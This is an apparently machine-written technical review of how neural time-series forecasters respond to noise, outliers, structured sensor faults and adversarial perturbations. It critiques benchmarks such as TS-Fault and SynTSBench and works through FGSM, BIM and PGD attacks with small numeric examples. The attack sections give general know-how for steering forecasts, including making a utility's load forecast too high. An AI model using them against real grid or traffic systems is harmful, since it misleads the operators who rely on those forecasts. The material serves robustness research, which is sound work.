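# Robustness of neural time-series forecasters to noise, outliers and adversarial perturbations, and the defences proposed

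## What is a neural forecaster, and when does it count as robust?

Time-series forecasting is the prediction of a quantity's future values from its recorded past. The quantity may be the load on an electricity grid, the share of a motorway lane that cars occupy, or the level of a river. A neural forecaster is a neural network trained on a long stretch of history to predict future values from each new window of recent ones. Grid operators, traffic authorities and hospitals act on such predictions, but the sensors and networks that supply the readings can break down or be tampered with. A forecaster is robust, roughly, if its predictions stay about as good when some of those readings are wrong. A precise definition must specify which readings may be wrong, how wrong they may be, and how to measure the quality of the predictions.

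### The task and its error measures

The look-back window is the L past steps that the forecaster receives, and the horizon is the H future steps that it predicts. Sliding both along the series one step at a time produces the training pairs. In the notation of *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026), a series v₁, …, v_T gives T − L − H + 1 pairs, each with input v_n, …, v_{n+L−1} and target v_{n+L}, …, v_{n+L+H−1}. ETTh1, a common test series, holds 17,420 hourly records from an electricity transformer in seven channels. With a window and horizon of 96 hours each, it yields 17,229 pairs, and each input shares 95 of its 96 time steps with the next.

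A point forecast gives one value for each future step, while a probabilistic forecast gives a distribution over possible values, or a few quantiles of it. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) judges such distributions by calibration and sharpness. A calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals contain the outcome about 90% of the time, and a sharp forecaster's intervals are narrow enough to be useful. Corrupted input can therefore make a probabilistic forecast worse even when its centre hardly moves, by making the intervals too narrow or too wide.

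The usual measures for point forecasts are the mean squared error (MSE), which averages the squared differences between prediction and outcome, and the mean absolute error (MAE), which averages the absolute differences. Squaring gives large misses more weight, so one miss of 2 adds as much to the MSE as four misses of 1. Researchers commonly subtract each channel's training mean and divide by its training standard deviation, so a model that always predicts the training mean has an MSE of about 1 if the test period resembles the training period. Clean error is the error on undisturbed input.

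### The model families

Linear forecasters compute each future value as a weighted sum of the values in the window. DLinear, the best-known one, splits the window into a trend and a seasonal part and applies one linear layer to each. It has no hidden layers or attention, yet *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026) cites 2023 work in which DLinear matched or beat far larger models on standard benchmarks.

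Recurrent networks process the window one step at a time, updating a vector called the hidden state with each new value. The LSTM and the GRU add gates that control how much enters the state and how much stays. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Time-Series Forecasting in 10 Years* that this one vector has to hold everything the forecast depends on, which makes long-range patterns hard to keep.

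Convolutional networks slide short filters along the window and combine local patterns into larger ones. A temporal convolutional network (TCN) spaces out the steps each filter covers so that it reaches far back, and uses no future steps. ModernTCN is a recent related model. Transformers use attention, which computes how much each position should contribute to the representation of every other position. PatchTST applies attention to short blocks of consecutive steps and handles each channel separately, whereas iTransformer applies it across channels.

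State-space models also carry a hidden state, but their update is simple enough for a computer to evaluate the whole window in parallel. Mamba is the usual example. Pretrained forecasters, or time-series foundation models, such as TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai, are trained on large collections of series and then applied to a new series without further training. *A Comparative Study of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Behavioural Forecasting* (2026) reports that TimesFM was trained on more than 100 billion time points.

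### Four kinds of disturbance

Random noise consists of small errors drawn independently for each step and channel. Every sensor produces some of it.

Outliers are isolated values far from the rest. Fox divided them into two types in 1972, according to a review by Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020) in *Forecasting*. An additive outlier is a recording error that leaves the underlying process unchanged. An innovation outlier is a real shock that also affects later values. Suppose a river loses a fifth of any excess over its normal level each day, and the gauge shows 5 units of excess. If debris has knocked the gauge, tomorrow's level will be normal, and a forecast of 4 units of excess will be wrong by 4. If a storm has raised the river, 4 is the right forecast, and a filter that deletes spikes would make the forecast too low. The two cases can look identical in the data when the forecast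 is made, and no defence against outliers fully solves this problem.

*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg et al., 2026) sorts sensor faults into faults of value (a constant offset, which it calls drift, or a loss of amplitude), timing (sections of the record that are stretched or compressed) and availability (a sensor stuck at its last reading, or a gap). It also counts noise and single spikes as value faults, so the boundaries between sensor faults, noise and outliers are partly a matter of convention. *TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu et al., 2026) distinguishes structured faults from noise by their dependence across time and channels. For example, a frozen sensor gives the same wrong value for hours, and an upstream fault can spread to other channels. Independent random errors do not reproduce such patterns, whatever their variance.

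An adversarial perturbation is a bounded change to the input, computed to alter the forecast as much as possible or to steer it towards a chosen target. It may change every time step slightly, as noise does, but unlike noise it depends on the model under attack. Windmann and colleagues therefore exclude such attacks from their fault scores, which use fixed fault mechanisms.

Both benchmarks disturb only the look-back window and keep the true future as the target. A lasting change in the process itself, such as a city starting to use more electricity, is a separate problem, because the readings are correct and the future really is different.

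All of these can affect a forecaster through its training data or through the input window it receives at prediction time. Petropoulos and colleagues describe both effects for classical statistical models. Outliers in the training data bias the estimated coefficients, which makes later forecasts worse even when the input window is clean. At prediction time, the outliers nearest the forecast origin (the last observed step) tend to do the most harm, because the most recent observations usually have the largest coefficients. Under a squared training loss, one residual of 5 counts as much as 2,500 residuals of 0.1, so some methods train with a loss that grows more slowly.

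### What an attacker may do

An attacker free to write anything into the window needs no cleverness, so a test of adversarial robustness has to set a limit, the perturbation budget. Researchers state it with a norm, a measure of the size of the change δ = (δ₁, …, δ_L):

- The ℓ0 norm is the number of steps that differ from the original.
- The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
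- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change at any single step.

According to Su and colleagues, the ℓ∞ norm is the most common choice. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 lets the attacker alter every reading by up to 0.1. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, argue that a single norm is too coarse for time series, where the number of altered steps and the size of each alteration both matter. They combine an ℓ0 limit on the number with an ℓ∞ limit on the size. With their 128-step window and a permitted share of one quarter, the attacker may change 32 readings, each by no more than a bound that scales with the window's variance.

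The attacker's access to the model matters too. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the architecture and parameters and can compute exactly how the forecast responds to each reading. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows neither, but may be able to submit inputs and see the forecasts, as a customer of a commercial service can. Alternatively, the attacker may compute the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it works on the target model.

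Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack pushes the forecast as far as possible from what it would otherwise have been, while a targeted attack pulls it towards a trajectory the attacker chooses. For example, an attacker who wants a utility to buy too much power has more use for a plausible forecast that is 10% too high than for an absurd one. Zhang and colleagues build target trajectories by multiplying the model's own forecast by a factor *a* and adding a time-dependent term *c*. A negative *a* inverts the forecast, a steadily growing *c* adds a drift, and a *c* that is non-zero at only a few steps shifts only those steps.

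### How far each disturbance moves a forecast

Suppose a linear forecaster predicts one future value from 96 readings, ŷ = w₁x₁ + … + w₉₆x₉₆, where 58 of the weights are 0.05 and the other 38 are −0.05. The weights sum to 1, so for a constant series the forecaster predicts the same constant. If each reading xᵢ changes by δᵢ, the forecast changes by exactly w₁δ₁ + … + w₉₆δ₉₆.

For independent noise of standard deviation σ, the variances of the 96 terms add, so the change in the forecast has variance σ²(w₁² + … + w₉₆²) and standard deviation σ times the ℓ2 norm of the weights. That norm is 0.05 × √96 ≈ 0.49. With σ = 0.1, the forecast typically moves by only about 0.05, because most of the individual errors cancel.

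An attacker who may change each reading by at most ε can prevent the cancelling by adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting it wherever the weight is negative, so that all 96 terms have the same sign. The forecast then moves by ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights (the sum of their absolute values), which is 0.1 × 4.8 = 0.48. No other change within the limit moves the forecast further, because each term already has its largest possible value.

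A single spike of size s moves the forecast by s times the weight at that time step, so by at most s times the largest weight. A spike of 5 at a step with weight 0.05 moves it by 5 × 0.05 = 0.25. This is about half as far as the attacker moves it, even though the spike is fifty times the size of the attacker's change at any one step.

The table compares this forecaster with the simplest one in use, which repeats the last value and so gives the final reading a weight of 1 and all the others a weight of 0.

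| Disturbance | What decides the movement | 96 weights of size 0.05 | Last value only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, standard deviation 0.1 | σ × ℓ2 norm of the weights | 0.05 (one standard deviation) | 0.10 (one standard deviation) |
| Worst change of at most 0.1 at every step | ε × ℓ1 norm of the weights | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Worst change of at most 0.1 at 24 steps | ε × sum of the 24 largest weights | 0.12 | 0.10 |
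| One spike of 5 at the worst place | s × largest weight | 0.25 | 5.00 |
| Constant offset of 0.1 on every reading | offset × sum of the signed weights | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Which of the two forecasters is more robust depends on the disturbance. Repeating the last value is almost five times better under the full attack but twenty times worse under the spike. A claim that a forecaster is robust is therefore incomplete without a named disturbance and budget.

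The ratio of an attack's effect to that of typical noise of the same size per step is the ℓ1 norm of the weights divided by their ℓ2 norm. It ranges from 1, when a single reading has all the weight, to √L, when all L weights are equal in size. For 96 equal weights the attack is 9.8 times as strong as the noise, and for 512 it would be 22.6 times as strong, so a forecaster can pass a noise test comfortably and still be easy to attack.

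Neural networks are nonlinear, but they respond to small input changes almost as a linear model would, with the derivative of the forecast with respect to each reading acting as that reading's weight. These derivatives vary from window to window. For a disturbance as large as the spike, this approximation can badly overestimate or underestimate the change in the forecast.

### The degradation ratio

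To compare models, researchers compute a degradation ratio, which is the error on disturbed input divided by the error on clean input. A ratio of 1 means the error is unchanged, and 2 means it has doubled. Windmann and colleagues compute the ratio from the MSE for each of eight fault types and report the highest. Zhao and colleagues use the same ratio and treat a value of 10 or more as a catastrophic failure.

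The ratio depends on both how far the disturbance moves the forecast and how accurate the clean forecast was. Let e be the error of the clean forecast and d the movement that the disturbance causes. The new squared error is (e + d)² = e² + 2ed + d². If e averages zero and is unrelated to d, the middle term averages out, and the ratio becomes 1 + (mean of d²) / (clean MSE). The attack above has d = 0.48, so d² = 0.23. This gives a ratio of 1.58 for a forecaster with a clean MSE of 0.4, 1.19 for a poor one with a clean MSE of 1.2, and 5.6 for an excellent one with a clean MSE of 0.05, although all three forecasts moved by the same amount. A model that ignores its input and always returns the same number has a ratio of exactly 1.

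With real models, choosing by the worst-fault ratio can mean picking the worse forecaster. On ETTh1, with all seven channels as targets and a horizon of 96, Windmann and colleagues found the lowest ratio for the GRU, 1.064, against 1.312 for PatchTST. But the GRU's MSE was 0.664 on clean data, worse than the 0.634 of a rule that repeats the previous day, and 0.707 under its worst fault. PatchTST's MSE rose from 0.431 to 0.566, so it was more accurate under its own worst fault than the GRU was on clean data.

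A small clean error distorts the ratio the other way, by inflating it. In the results of Zhao and colleagues, faults raised the MSE of N-BEATS, a network built from stacked fully connected blocks, by 21.1, and that of the transformer FEDformer by 23.2. Yet N-BEATS had a ratio of 54.6 and FEDformer only 22.6, because the clean error of N-BEATS was less than half that of FEDformer.

A low ratio can still reflect real robustness. In the same tests, the LSTM had a ratio of 1.07 and ranked only 14th of 21 models on clean data, a pattern similar to the GRU's. But its MSE under faults was 0.78, against 21.6 for N-BEATS, the most accurate model on clean data. The absolute errors are needed to judge whether a low ratio reflects robustness, and both groups report them beside the ratio.

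### How forecasting differs from image classification

Most attack methods, and many defences, come from research on image classifiers. An attack on a classifier succeeds when it changes the predicted label, and a perturbation that does not cross the boundary between two labels leaves the output unchanged. A forecast is numerical, and nearly every change to the input moves it a little, so there is no natural line between a successful attack and a failed one. A guarantee of robustness therefore has to limit how far the forecast can move.

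The attacker of a forecaster also doesn't know the right answer at the time of the attack. Someone who alters a picture of a cat knows that it shows a cat, but nobody knows next week's electricity load. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the attacker push the forecast away from the model's own clean prediction. Su and colleagues define the attack as maximising the error against the true future, which is available in a recorded dataset but not to an attacker on a live system. The choice of definition changes the measured error considerably. If the errors of the earlier forecaster, with its clean MSE of 0.4, are normally distributed around zero, an attacker who doesn't know the future moves the forecast by 0.48 in a direction unrelated to the error, and the ratio of attacked to clean MSE is 1.58. An attacker who knows the future always pushes the forecast further in the direction of its existing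 error, so the middle term 2ed is always positive. The MSE then rises to about 1.11, a ratio of 2.8 for the same model and the same budget.

Finally, a forecaster's input windows overlap, whereas an image classifier processes each picture separately. With a look-back window of 96 steps, one reading appears in 96 successive inputs, at a different position each time. An attack computed separately for each window may therefore require up to 96 different values for the same reading. Su and colleagues object that a single historical record cannot contain them all.

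## How much do noise, outliers and sensor faults harm forecasts?

Random noise and isolated faults in a long window do little harm to most neural forecasters, but a large false shift that lasts until the forecast origin can increase the error several hundredfold. Most of the evidence below comes from two benchmarks. One uses synthetic signals, for which the correct forecast is known exactly, and the other injects structured faults into six standard datasets.

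### Random noise

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SynTSBench*, built their noise test from five signals: a straight line, an S-shaped logistic curve, a sine wave, and sums of two and of five sine waves. They added Gaussian noise at set signal-to-noise ratios, defined in decibels as 10 log₁₀(signal variance / noise variance), so the signal has 100 times the variance of the noise at 20 dB, the same variance at 0 dB, and a tenth of it at −10 dB. They trained each forecaster on the noisy series, with a window and a horizon of 96 steps each. The paper gives the number of models as twelve, but its results cover fifteen.

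Because they made the signals themselves, they could compute two errors for every forecast. Let x be the true signal at a future step, ε the noise, y = x + ε the noisy observation and ŷ the forecast. Then

(y − ŷ)² = (x − ŷ)² + 2ε(x − ŷ) + ε².

No forecaster can predict the future noise, so over a long enough test the middle term averages zero. The error against the observation then equals the error against the true signal plus the noise variance. Since the noise variance is the same for every model, the two errors rank the models identically. In a finite test with heavy noise, the rankings may differ, because the noise variance is so much larger than the differences between models that even a small remainder of the middle term can reverse the order.

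At −10 dB, scoring forecasts against the noisy observations instead of the true signal reversed the ranking of two models. Against the observations, CATS, a transformer that uses only cross-attention, had an MSE of 1.0431 and iTransformer had 1.0509, while a perfect forecaster would have had 1.0045. Against the true signal, CATS had the higher error, at 0.0533 to iTransformer's 0.0432. Even when the ranking is the same, scoring against the observations hides most of the difference between models. PatchTST's error against the observations was only 5% higher than that of TimesNet, a convolutional network that arranges the series by its periods, but its error against the true signal was more than three times as high. Real records contain only the noisy observations, so a comparison on data from a poor sensor can make a good and a bad forecaster look almost the same.

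The better models also average out noise well, judging by their true-signal errors. TimesNet's error was 2.8% of the noise variance at 10 dB, 2.7% at 0 dB and 2.5% at −10 dB. A linear forecaster that averaged 40 readings with equal weights would let through about the same share (1/40, or 2.5%). Even at 0 dB, where the noise is as strong as the signal, TimesNet's forecast therefore follows the signal closely.

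Other models did much worse. N-HiTS, a stack of fully connected blocks that work at several time scales, had an error of only 0.00004 without noise but 1.2221 against the true signal at −10 dB. That is more than the variance of the noise, and Tan and colleagues attribute it to overfitting. They also conclude that transformers degrade the most as noise increases. Their results only partly support this, because N-HiTS, which is not a transformer, had 15 times the error of the worst transformer, PatchTST, and iTransformer did better than two other non-transformers, DLinear and N-BEATS.

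Tan and colleagues then replaced the Gaussian noise with other kinds, including heavy-tailed ones that produce occasional extreme values. PaiFilter, which filters the series by frequency before a small fully connected network makes the forecast, had the lowest error or tied for it under all the heavy-tailed kinds. The margins were tiny, though, and the paper gives no error bars. Under noise from a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, PaiFilter's error was 0.0178 and TimesNet's was 0.0179. The results also can't show whether heavy-tailed noise is worse than Gaussian noise of the same strength. The most extreme type tested, Lévy stable noise, has infinite variance, so the usual signal-to-noise ratio is undefined for it.

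### Outliers in the training history

For the outlier tests, Tan and colleagues took signals with 20 dB of noise and added isolated spikes at 0.5% to 10% of time steps, or one, three or five longer pulses. They also tested shifts in level and trend. They placed all these anomalies in the first 80% of each series, which was used for training and validation, and none in the final 20%, which was used for testing. The results therefore show how well models forecast after learning from contaminated data when almost all their test inputs are free of anomalies. They don't show how a spike in the input window affects a forecast.

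With spikes at 10% of steps, MSE hardly changed for PaiFilter (0.0205 to 0.0209) or for TimeMixer, a fully connected network that combines several time scales (0.0206 in both cases). TimesNet was the best model under extreme noise, but its MSE rose from 0.0203 to 0.0542 with spikes, so a model that resists noise well may not resist outliers well. MSE rose from 0.0277 to 0.2046 for TSMixer, whose fully connected layers mix time steps and channels in turn, and it rose tenfold to 0.4161 for N-HiTS.

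Adding outliers lowered the error of some models. N-BEATS improved from 0.0225 to 0.0191, and the recurrent network SegRNN from 0.0863 to 0.0669. This is probably because the spikes inflated the training standard deviation used to scale the data, which makes every error look smaller, rather than because the models learned anything from false readings. If so, the figures understate the harm for all the models. The pulse results are also erratic: N-HiTS had an MSE of 0.04 with one pulse in the history, 42.4 with three and 3.9 with five. Training seems to have failed in particular runs, but estimating how often that would happen requires repeated runs.

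### Four structured faults

In *TS-Fault*, Zhao and colleagues tested 21 forecasters, from classical statistical methods to pretrained models, on simulated versions of the structured faults that occur in real sensors. They used four electricity-transformer datasets with 7 channels each, an electricity-load dataset with 321 channels and a weather dataset with 21. Each forecaster received 336 time steps as input and predicted the next 96.

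Six datasets, four fault modes and five difficulty levels make 120 configurations, each with 20 pairs of windows. In each pair the model forecasts the same clean future twice, once from the clean window and once from the faulty one. Zhao and colleagues chose the position of the fault with a score that favours stretches where the series changes its behaviour, stands near a peak or trough of its main cycle, or fluctuates strongly. The score also rises if hiding the stretch changes a reference model's forecast. The four modes work as follows:

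- Mode I, the time-warped shock, adds a spike, a decaying burst or a brief level shift to a stretch of the window, and then moves, stretches or unevenly distorts that stretch in time. A sensor that saturates while its data pass through a faulty buffer could produce such a record.
- Mode II, the dependency fracture, adds a common event to a group of closely related channels but gives them the wrong delays, strengths or even signs. Each channel looks plausible by itself, while the relations between them are false.
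- Mode III, regime-transition missingness, rewrites the series from a switching point τ onwards. The trend T at time t becomes T + Δβ(t − τ) + Δb, a new slope plus a jump, and the seasonal pattern and the fluctuations change too. Blocks of readings also go missing, most often around the switch.
- Mode IV, the cascading failure, makes one or more upstream sensors drift, saturate, freeze or lose resolution. The error then spreads to other channels with a delay and a gradual decay, and those channels start to lose readings as well.

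Zhao and colleagues call Modes I and II observation-level faults, because only the readings are wrong, and Modes III and IV mechanism-level faults, because these are meant to represent a change in the process that generates the data.

The median rise in MSE was about 3.7% in Mode I and 0.1% in Mode II, but roughly 18,000% in Mode III and 1,400% in Mode IV. A model's error rose at least tenfold in 884 cases, all of them in Mode III (537) or Mode IV (347). The table lists eleven of the models in order of clean accuracy, with the median rise in MSE for each mode and the robustness rank that Zhao and colleagues assign.

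| Forecaster | Clean MSE (rank) | Mean MSE under faults (rank) | Mode I | Mode II | Mode III | Mode IV | Robustness rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS | 0.449 (1) | 21.6 (4) | 6% | 0% | 15,300% | 465% | 7 |
| TimesFM | 0.516 (2) | 162.7 (20) | 8% | 1% | 87,200% | 10,200% | 18 |
| iTransformer | 0.529 (3) | 83.2 (11) | 11% | 2% | 38,000% | 3,400% | 21 |
| PatchTST | 0.551 (6) | 86.6 (12) | 13% | 1% | 37,300% | 2,900% | 14 |
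| DLinear | 0.562 (7) | 66.9 (9) | 7% | 1% | 25,400% | 1,800% | 20 |
| Chronos | 0.613 (11) | 165.6 (21) | 3% | 0% | 69,000% | 5,800% | 17 |
| GRU | 0.680 (12) | 0.775 (1) | 0% | 0% | 26% | 23% | 3 |
| Moirai | 0.682 (13) | 153.1 (19) | 2% | 0% | 45,800% | 4,900% | 10 |
| LSTM | 0.733 (14) | 0.780 (2) | 0% | 0% | 9% | 8% | 2 |
| TCN | 0.874 (16) | 7.39 (3) | 0% | 0% | 900% | 57% | 1 |
| Last value repeated | 1.238 (21) | 129.5 (18) | 0% | 0% | 27,400% | 2,100% | 4 |

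### The size of the injected changes

Forecasting by repeating the last value involves no learning, so the 27,400% rise in its error in Mode III can't be due to faults disrupting a learned pattern. The faults must be very large, although Zhao and colleagues don't give their sizes in numbers.

The last-value forecaster gives an estimate of the fault sizes, because its forecast moves by exactly as much as the last reading. Its average MSE rises from 1.24 to 129.5. Modes I and II typically leave its error unchanged, so nearly all of this rise comes from the other two modes, where the average rise is about 257. The square root of 257, about 16, is the typical displacement of the last reading, in training standard deviations if the data are scaled in the usual way, as the clean errors suggest. The same calculation gives about 4.7 standard deviations at the mildest difficulty level and 24 at the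 hardest. A simple check for values outside the historical range would catch a reading that is wrong by 24 standard deviations before it reached any forecaster.

In their sensor-fault benchmark, Windmann and colleagues measured a worst-fault degradation ratio of 1.312 for PatchTST on ETTh1. Zhao and colleagues found an average ratio of 190.4 on the same dataset. The two studies used different fault settings, so both results can be correct, but neither shows how fragile PatchTST is in general.

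The sizes also cast doubt on the contrast between observation-level and mechanism-level faults. In Mode III the false slope grows with the time since the switch, so it most distorts the last reading, which usually matters most for the forecast. In Mode I the shock typically does not affect the last reading, as the last-value forecaster's unchanged error shows. Zhao and colleagues did not match the modes on size or position, so the modes differ in more than the kind of fault. A spike of 16 standard deviations at the forecast origin might also be catastrophic, and a regime change of half a standard deviation might be harmless.

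The name "mechanism-level" is also misleading because the input window in *TS-Fault* shows a change of regime that never took place, and the future always stays in the old regime. When a real grid enters emergency operation, the emergency continues over the next hours, so a forecaster should follow the new pattern. Mode III, by contrast, is in effect a large false reading with a realistic shape, and a model that adapts quickly to real changes will do badly on it.

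### Why the LSTM and the GRU barely react

Faults hardly raise the average MSE of the two recurrent networks, far less than they do for the other models. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to smoothing, in which the hidden state mixes each new reading with many earlier ones and so dilutes the fault.

A simpler explanation is that these networks can't respond strongly to extreme values. An LSTM keeps each component of its hidden state between −1 and 1, and a GRU normally does too. If a linear layer turns this state into the forecast, as is common, the forecast has a fixed maximum and minimum whatever the input.

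The results across difficulty levels fit a limit on the LSTM's response much better than smoothing that removes a fixed share of each fault. With such smoothing, the added error would grow with the square of the fault's size. The displacement of the last reading grows about fivefold from the mildest to the hardest level, so the added error would grow about 26-fold. The total MSE of the last-value forecaster and DLinear, which are both linear, did rise about 23-fold. The LSTM's total MSE rose only from 0.77 to 0.79. Its added error, measured from its average clean error, rose from about 0.04 to about 0.06, whereas smoothing of that kind would have raised it to nearly 1.

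The LSTM still uses its input, since even with faults its MSE stays below the value of about 1 that comes from always predicting the training mean. But if it responds little to a false jump of 20 standard deviations, it may also respond too little to a real one, and a benchmark in which every jump is false can't measure this. It would help to repeat the test with the inputs of the other 19 models clipped to the range of the training data, which Zhao and colleagues did not try. If their errors fell to the LSTM's level, its advantage would come from limiting extreme values rather than from recurrence, and users could get the same benefit while keeping the more accurate models.

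### Does clean accuracy predict robustness?

*TS-Fault* claims that more accurate models are more fragile. Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by MSE on clean data and by median relative degradation, and found a Spearman correlation (a correlation between rankings, which runs from −1 to 1) of −0.544, with p = 0.011. They conclude that choosing a forecaster by its accuracy on clean data can be worse than choosing at random.

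The robustness measure accounts for at least part of this. Relative degradation is the degradation ratio minus 1, so a small clean error inflates it in the same way. If faults added the same amount to every model's MSE, the correlation would be −1, even though the faults had harmed every model equally.

The median causes a further distortion. Half of the configurations belong to Modes I and II, where faults do little harm, so the median over all configurations lies at the border between the harmless and harmful halves and barely reflects how bad the harmful half is. This is why the last-value forecaster ranks fourth in robustness despite an average MSE of 129.5 under faults, and why the TCN ranks first although its error is more than nine times the LSTM's. Zhao and colleagues reasonably chose the median so that a few extreme configurations would not decide the ranking, but users most need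 to know about those configurations.

Ranking the models by average MSE under faults instead changes the correlation with clean accuracy to about +0.05. Zhao and colleagues mention this ranking and say it also shows that clean accuracy does not predict robustness. Both measures support that claim, but only theirs supports the stronger claim that more accurate models tend to be less robust. N-BEATS, the most accurate model on clean data, had the fourth-lowest error of the 21 models under faults.

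They also computed the correlation separately for each mode, this time evidently ranking the models under faults by error rather than by relative degradation. It was 0.925 for Mode I, 0.952 for Mode II, 0.032 for Mode III and 0.055 for Mode IV. The high values for Modes I and II are unsurprising, since errors that rise by only a few per cent rarely change the ranking. Clean accuracy doesn't predict which model will have the lowest error under very large false shifts, as the results for Modes III and IV show. Correlations for each of the five difficulty levels could show how large a shift has to be before clean accuracy stops predicting the ranking, which would be more useful to know, but Zhao and colleagues don't report them.

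On clean data, N-BEATS is the most accurate model and TimesFM is second, while Chronos ranks 11th and Moirai 13th, just behind the GRU. This contradicts the abstract's claim that the pretrained models have the highest clean accuracy, although TimesFM does rank first on MAE. All three pretrained models are also fragile in absolute terms. Their errors under faults exceed even those of the last-value forecaster, which suggests that they continue the false trend beyond the window.

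Zhao and colleagues also argue that harm grows with the number of channels, but their results don't consistently support this. They cite TimesFM's ratio, which reaches 2,090 on the 321-channel electricity data and is much lower on the weather data, which they call low-dimensional. But the weather data has 21 channels, and the ratios are higher on the transformer datasets, which have seven. TimesFM's MSE under faults was also lower on the electricity data (214) than on ETTh1 (234), which has seven channels. The ratio on the electricity data is so high because the clean error is only about 0.1.

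### The case for scenario-based tests

Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026), who also wrote *TS-Fault* with two others, make the general argument for this kind of benchmark in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*. They propose that every test case should have a named scenario, an explicit rule that produces the failure, and a difficulty score. The four families of failure they describe are nearly identical to the four modes in *TS-Fault*. The position paper reports no experiments, so it adds reasons for the approach but no independent evidence for the *TS-Fault* results.

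*TS-Fault* starts from the correct premise that independent noise can't reproduce structured faults. This justifies testing such faults alongside noise.

The second concerns pretrained models, whose training data may already include the public test sets. The authors argue that a fault constructed at test time is new even to a model that has memorised the series. This makes memorisation harder to exploit, but if the target is the original future, as in *TS-Fault*, a model could in principle still recognise the undamaged part of the window and recall what came next.

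The third reason is that operators need to know under what conditions a forecast fails, which an average error doesn't show. The examples given are the Texas winter storm of February 2021, when record heating demand, frozen power plants and sensor outages occurred together, and the Covid-19 lockdowns, when demand models made errors several times their usual size. In both cases demand itself changed, so a test that alters only the input and keeps the original future values can't reproduce that part of the failure. The position paper's framework allows the future values to change too, but *TS-Fault* doesn't use this option.

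Zhao and colleagues respond to the objection that invented faults are less realistic than recorded ones. They argue that a fault's realism depends on its structure, not on whether it has happened, and that recorded disasters are too rare to test models thoroughly. Developers of self-driving cars use constructed scenarios for the same reason. The argument about structure is reasonable, but realism also depends on the size of a fault. *TS-Fault* does not compare its fault sizes with incident records, and it leaves large-scale field validation to future work.

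Another objection is that developers will tune their models to the published scenarios. The paper suggests publishing the parameters but keeping some combinations of them secret for the final test. This would protect against tuning to particular values, though a model could still gain from learning the general form of the four faults.

The position paper also requires tests to vary a change in the process and the loss of readings independently, so that researchers can tell how much each contributes to the error. *TS-Fault*, a benchmark by the same authors, only partly meets this standard because each step up in difficulty raises every component of a fault at once. Researchers therefore can't divide the 27,400% in Mode III between the false trend, the altered seasonal pattern and the missing readings. A user who wants to know which of these to guard against has to test each one separately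 first.

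## How is a small change found that ruins a forecast?

An attacker computes the change from the model itself, whereas simulated faults follow the same rules for every model. The tools are much the same as those used in training, which adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error on fixed data. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input to increase the error.

### The objective

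Let x be the look-back window, f the forecaster, δ the change to the window and S the set of changes that the budget allows. Zhang and colleagues write untargeted and targeted attacks as one problem:

maximise σ · loss(f(x + δ), y) over all δ in S

Here y is a reference sequence, and the loss is an error measure such as the MSE. The attack pushes the forecast away from y when σ = +1 and towards y when σ = −1.

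In the untargeted attacks of Zhang and colleagues, y is the model's clean forecast f(x), which anyone who can run the model can compute. When the model is accurate, this forecast is a good substitute for the unknown future values. If the clean forecast is off by 0.1 and the attack moves it by 0.5, the new forecast is off by at least 0.4.

Targets should also be based on the model's forecast rather than the truth, as a test in *Fre-CW* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates. Its target was a sequence y plus 10% of y's absolute value. Here y is evidently the true future, because the clean forecasts start about as far from the target as such models' forecasts usually are from the truth. If the standardised values average about 0.8 in size, as normally distributed values would, the target is only about 0.08 from the truth on average. On ETTm1, a 15-minute version of the ETTh1 transformer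 data, the attack reduced the mean absolute distance between PatchTST's forecast and the target from 0.358 to 0.198. The attacked forecast was therefore at most about 0.28 from the truth and the clean one at least about 0.28, so the attack almost certainly made the forecast more accurate. The test shows that an attacker can steer PatchTST, but not that this attack does damage.

### From one gradient step to PGD

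In 2014 Goodfellow and others introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) for image classifiers. It computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the rate at which the loss rises with each input value, and keeps only the signs:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(f(x), y))

Every reading moves by the full limit ε, in whichever direction raises the loss.

For example, a forecaster with weights 0.5, −0.3 and 0.8, given the window (4, 1, 1), forecasts 2.0 − 0.3 + 0.8 = 2.5. If the true value is 2.4, the squared error is 0.01. The gradient of that error with respect to each reading is 2 × (2.5 − 2.4) times the reading's weight, which gives (0.10, −0.06, 0.16). Shifting each reading by ε = 0.1 in the direction of its gradient's sign changes the window to (4.1, 0.9, 1.1). The forecast rises to 2.05 − 0.27 + 0.88 = 2.66, and the squared error to 0.068. If the true value were 2.6, all three signs would flip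 and the forecast would fall to 2.34.

This step fails when the reference is the model's own forecast. The term in brackets becomes 2.5 − 2.5 = 0, so the gradient is zero and the step changes no readings. An attack using this reference therefore has to start from a window that already differs slightly from the original.

The basic iterative method (BIM), which Kurakin and others introduced in 2016, takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

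δₖ₊₁ = clip(δₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(f(x + δₖ), y)), −ε, ε)

The clip function moves any value outside the range from −ε to ε to the nearest limit. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update but starts from a random point within the budget. According to Su and colleagues, a random start helps the search avoid poor local maxima. It also removes the zero-gradient problem. For other kinds of budget, PGD replaces the clipping with a projection, which moves δ to the nearest change within the budget.

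Suppose PGD attacks the three-weight forecaster from the random start δ = (0.02, 0.05, −0.01), with the clean forecast as the reference and α = 0.04. The start lowers the forecast by 0.013, so following the gradient lowers it further. Three steps take δ to (−0.02, 0.09, −0.05), then (−0.06, 0.10, −0.09), then (−0.10, 0.10, −0.10), which lowers the forecast to 2.34. A different start could have raised it to 2.66. Both results are equally far from the clean forecast of 2.5 because the model is linear. In a neural network, one direction may do far more harm, so careful testers run PGD from several starts and keep the worst result.

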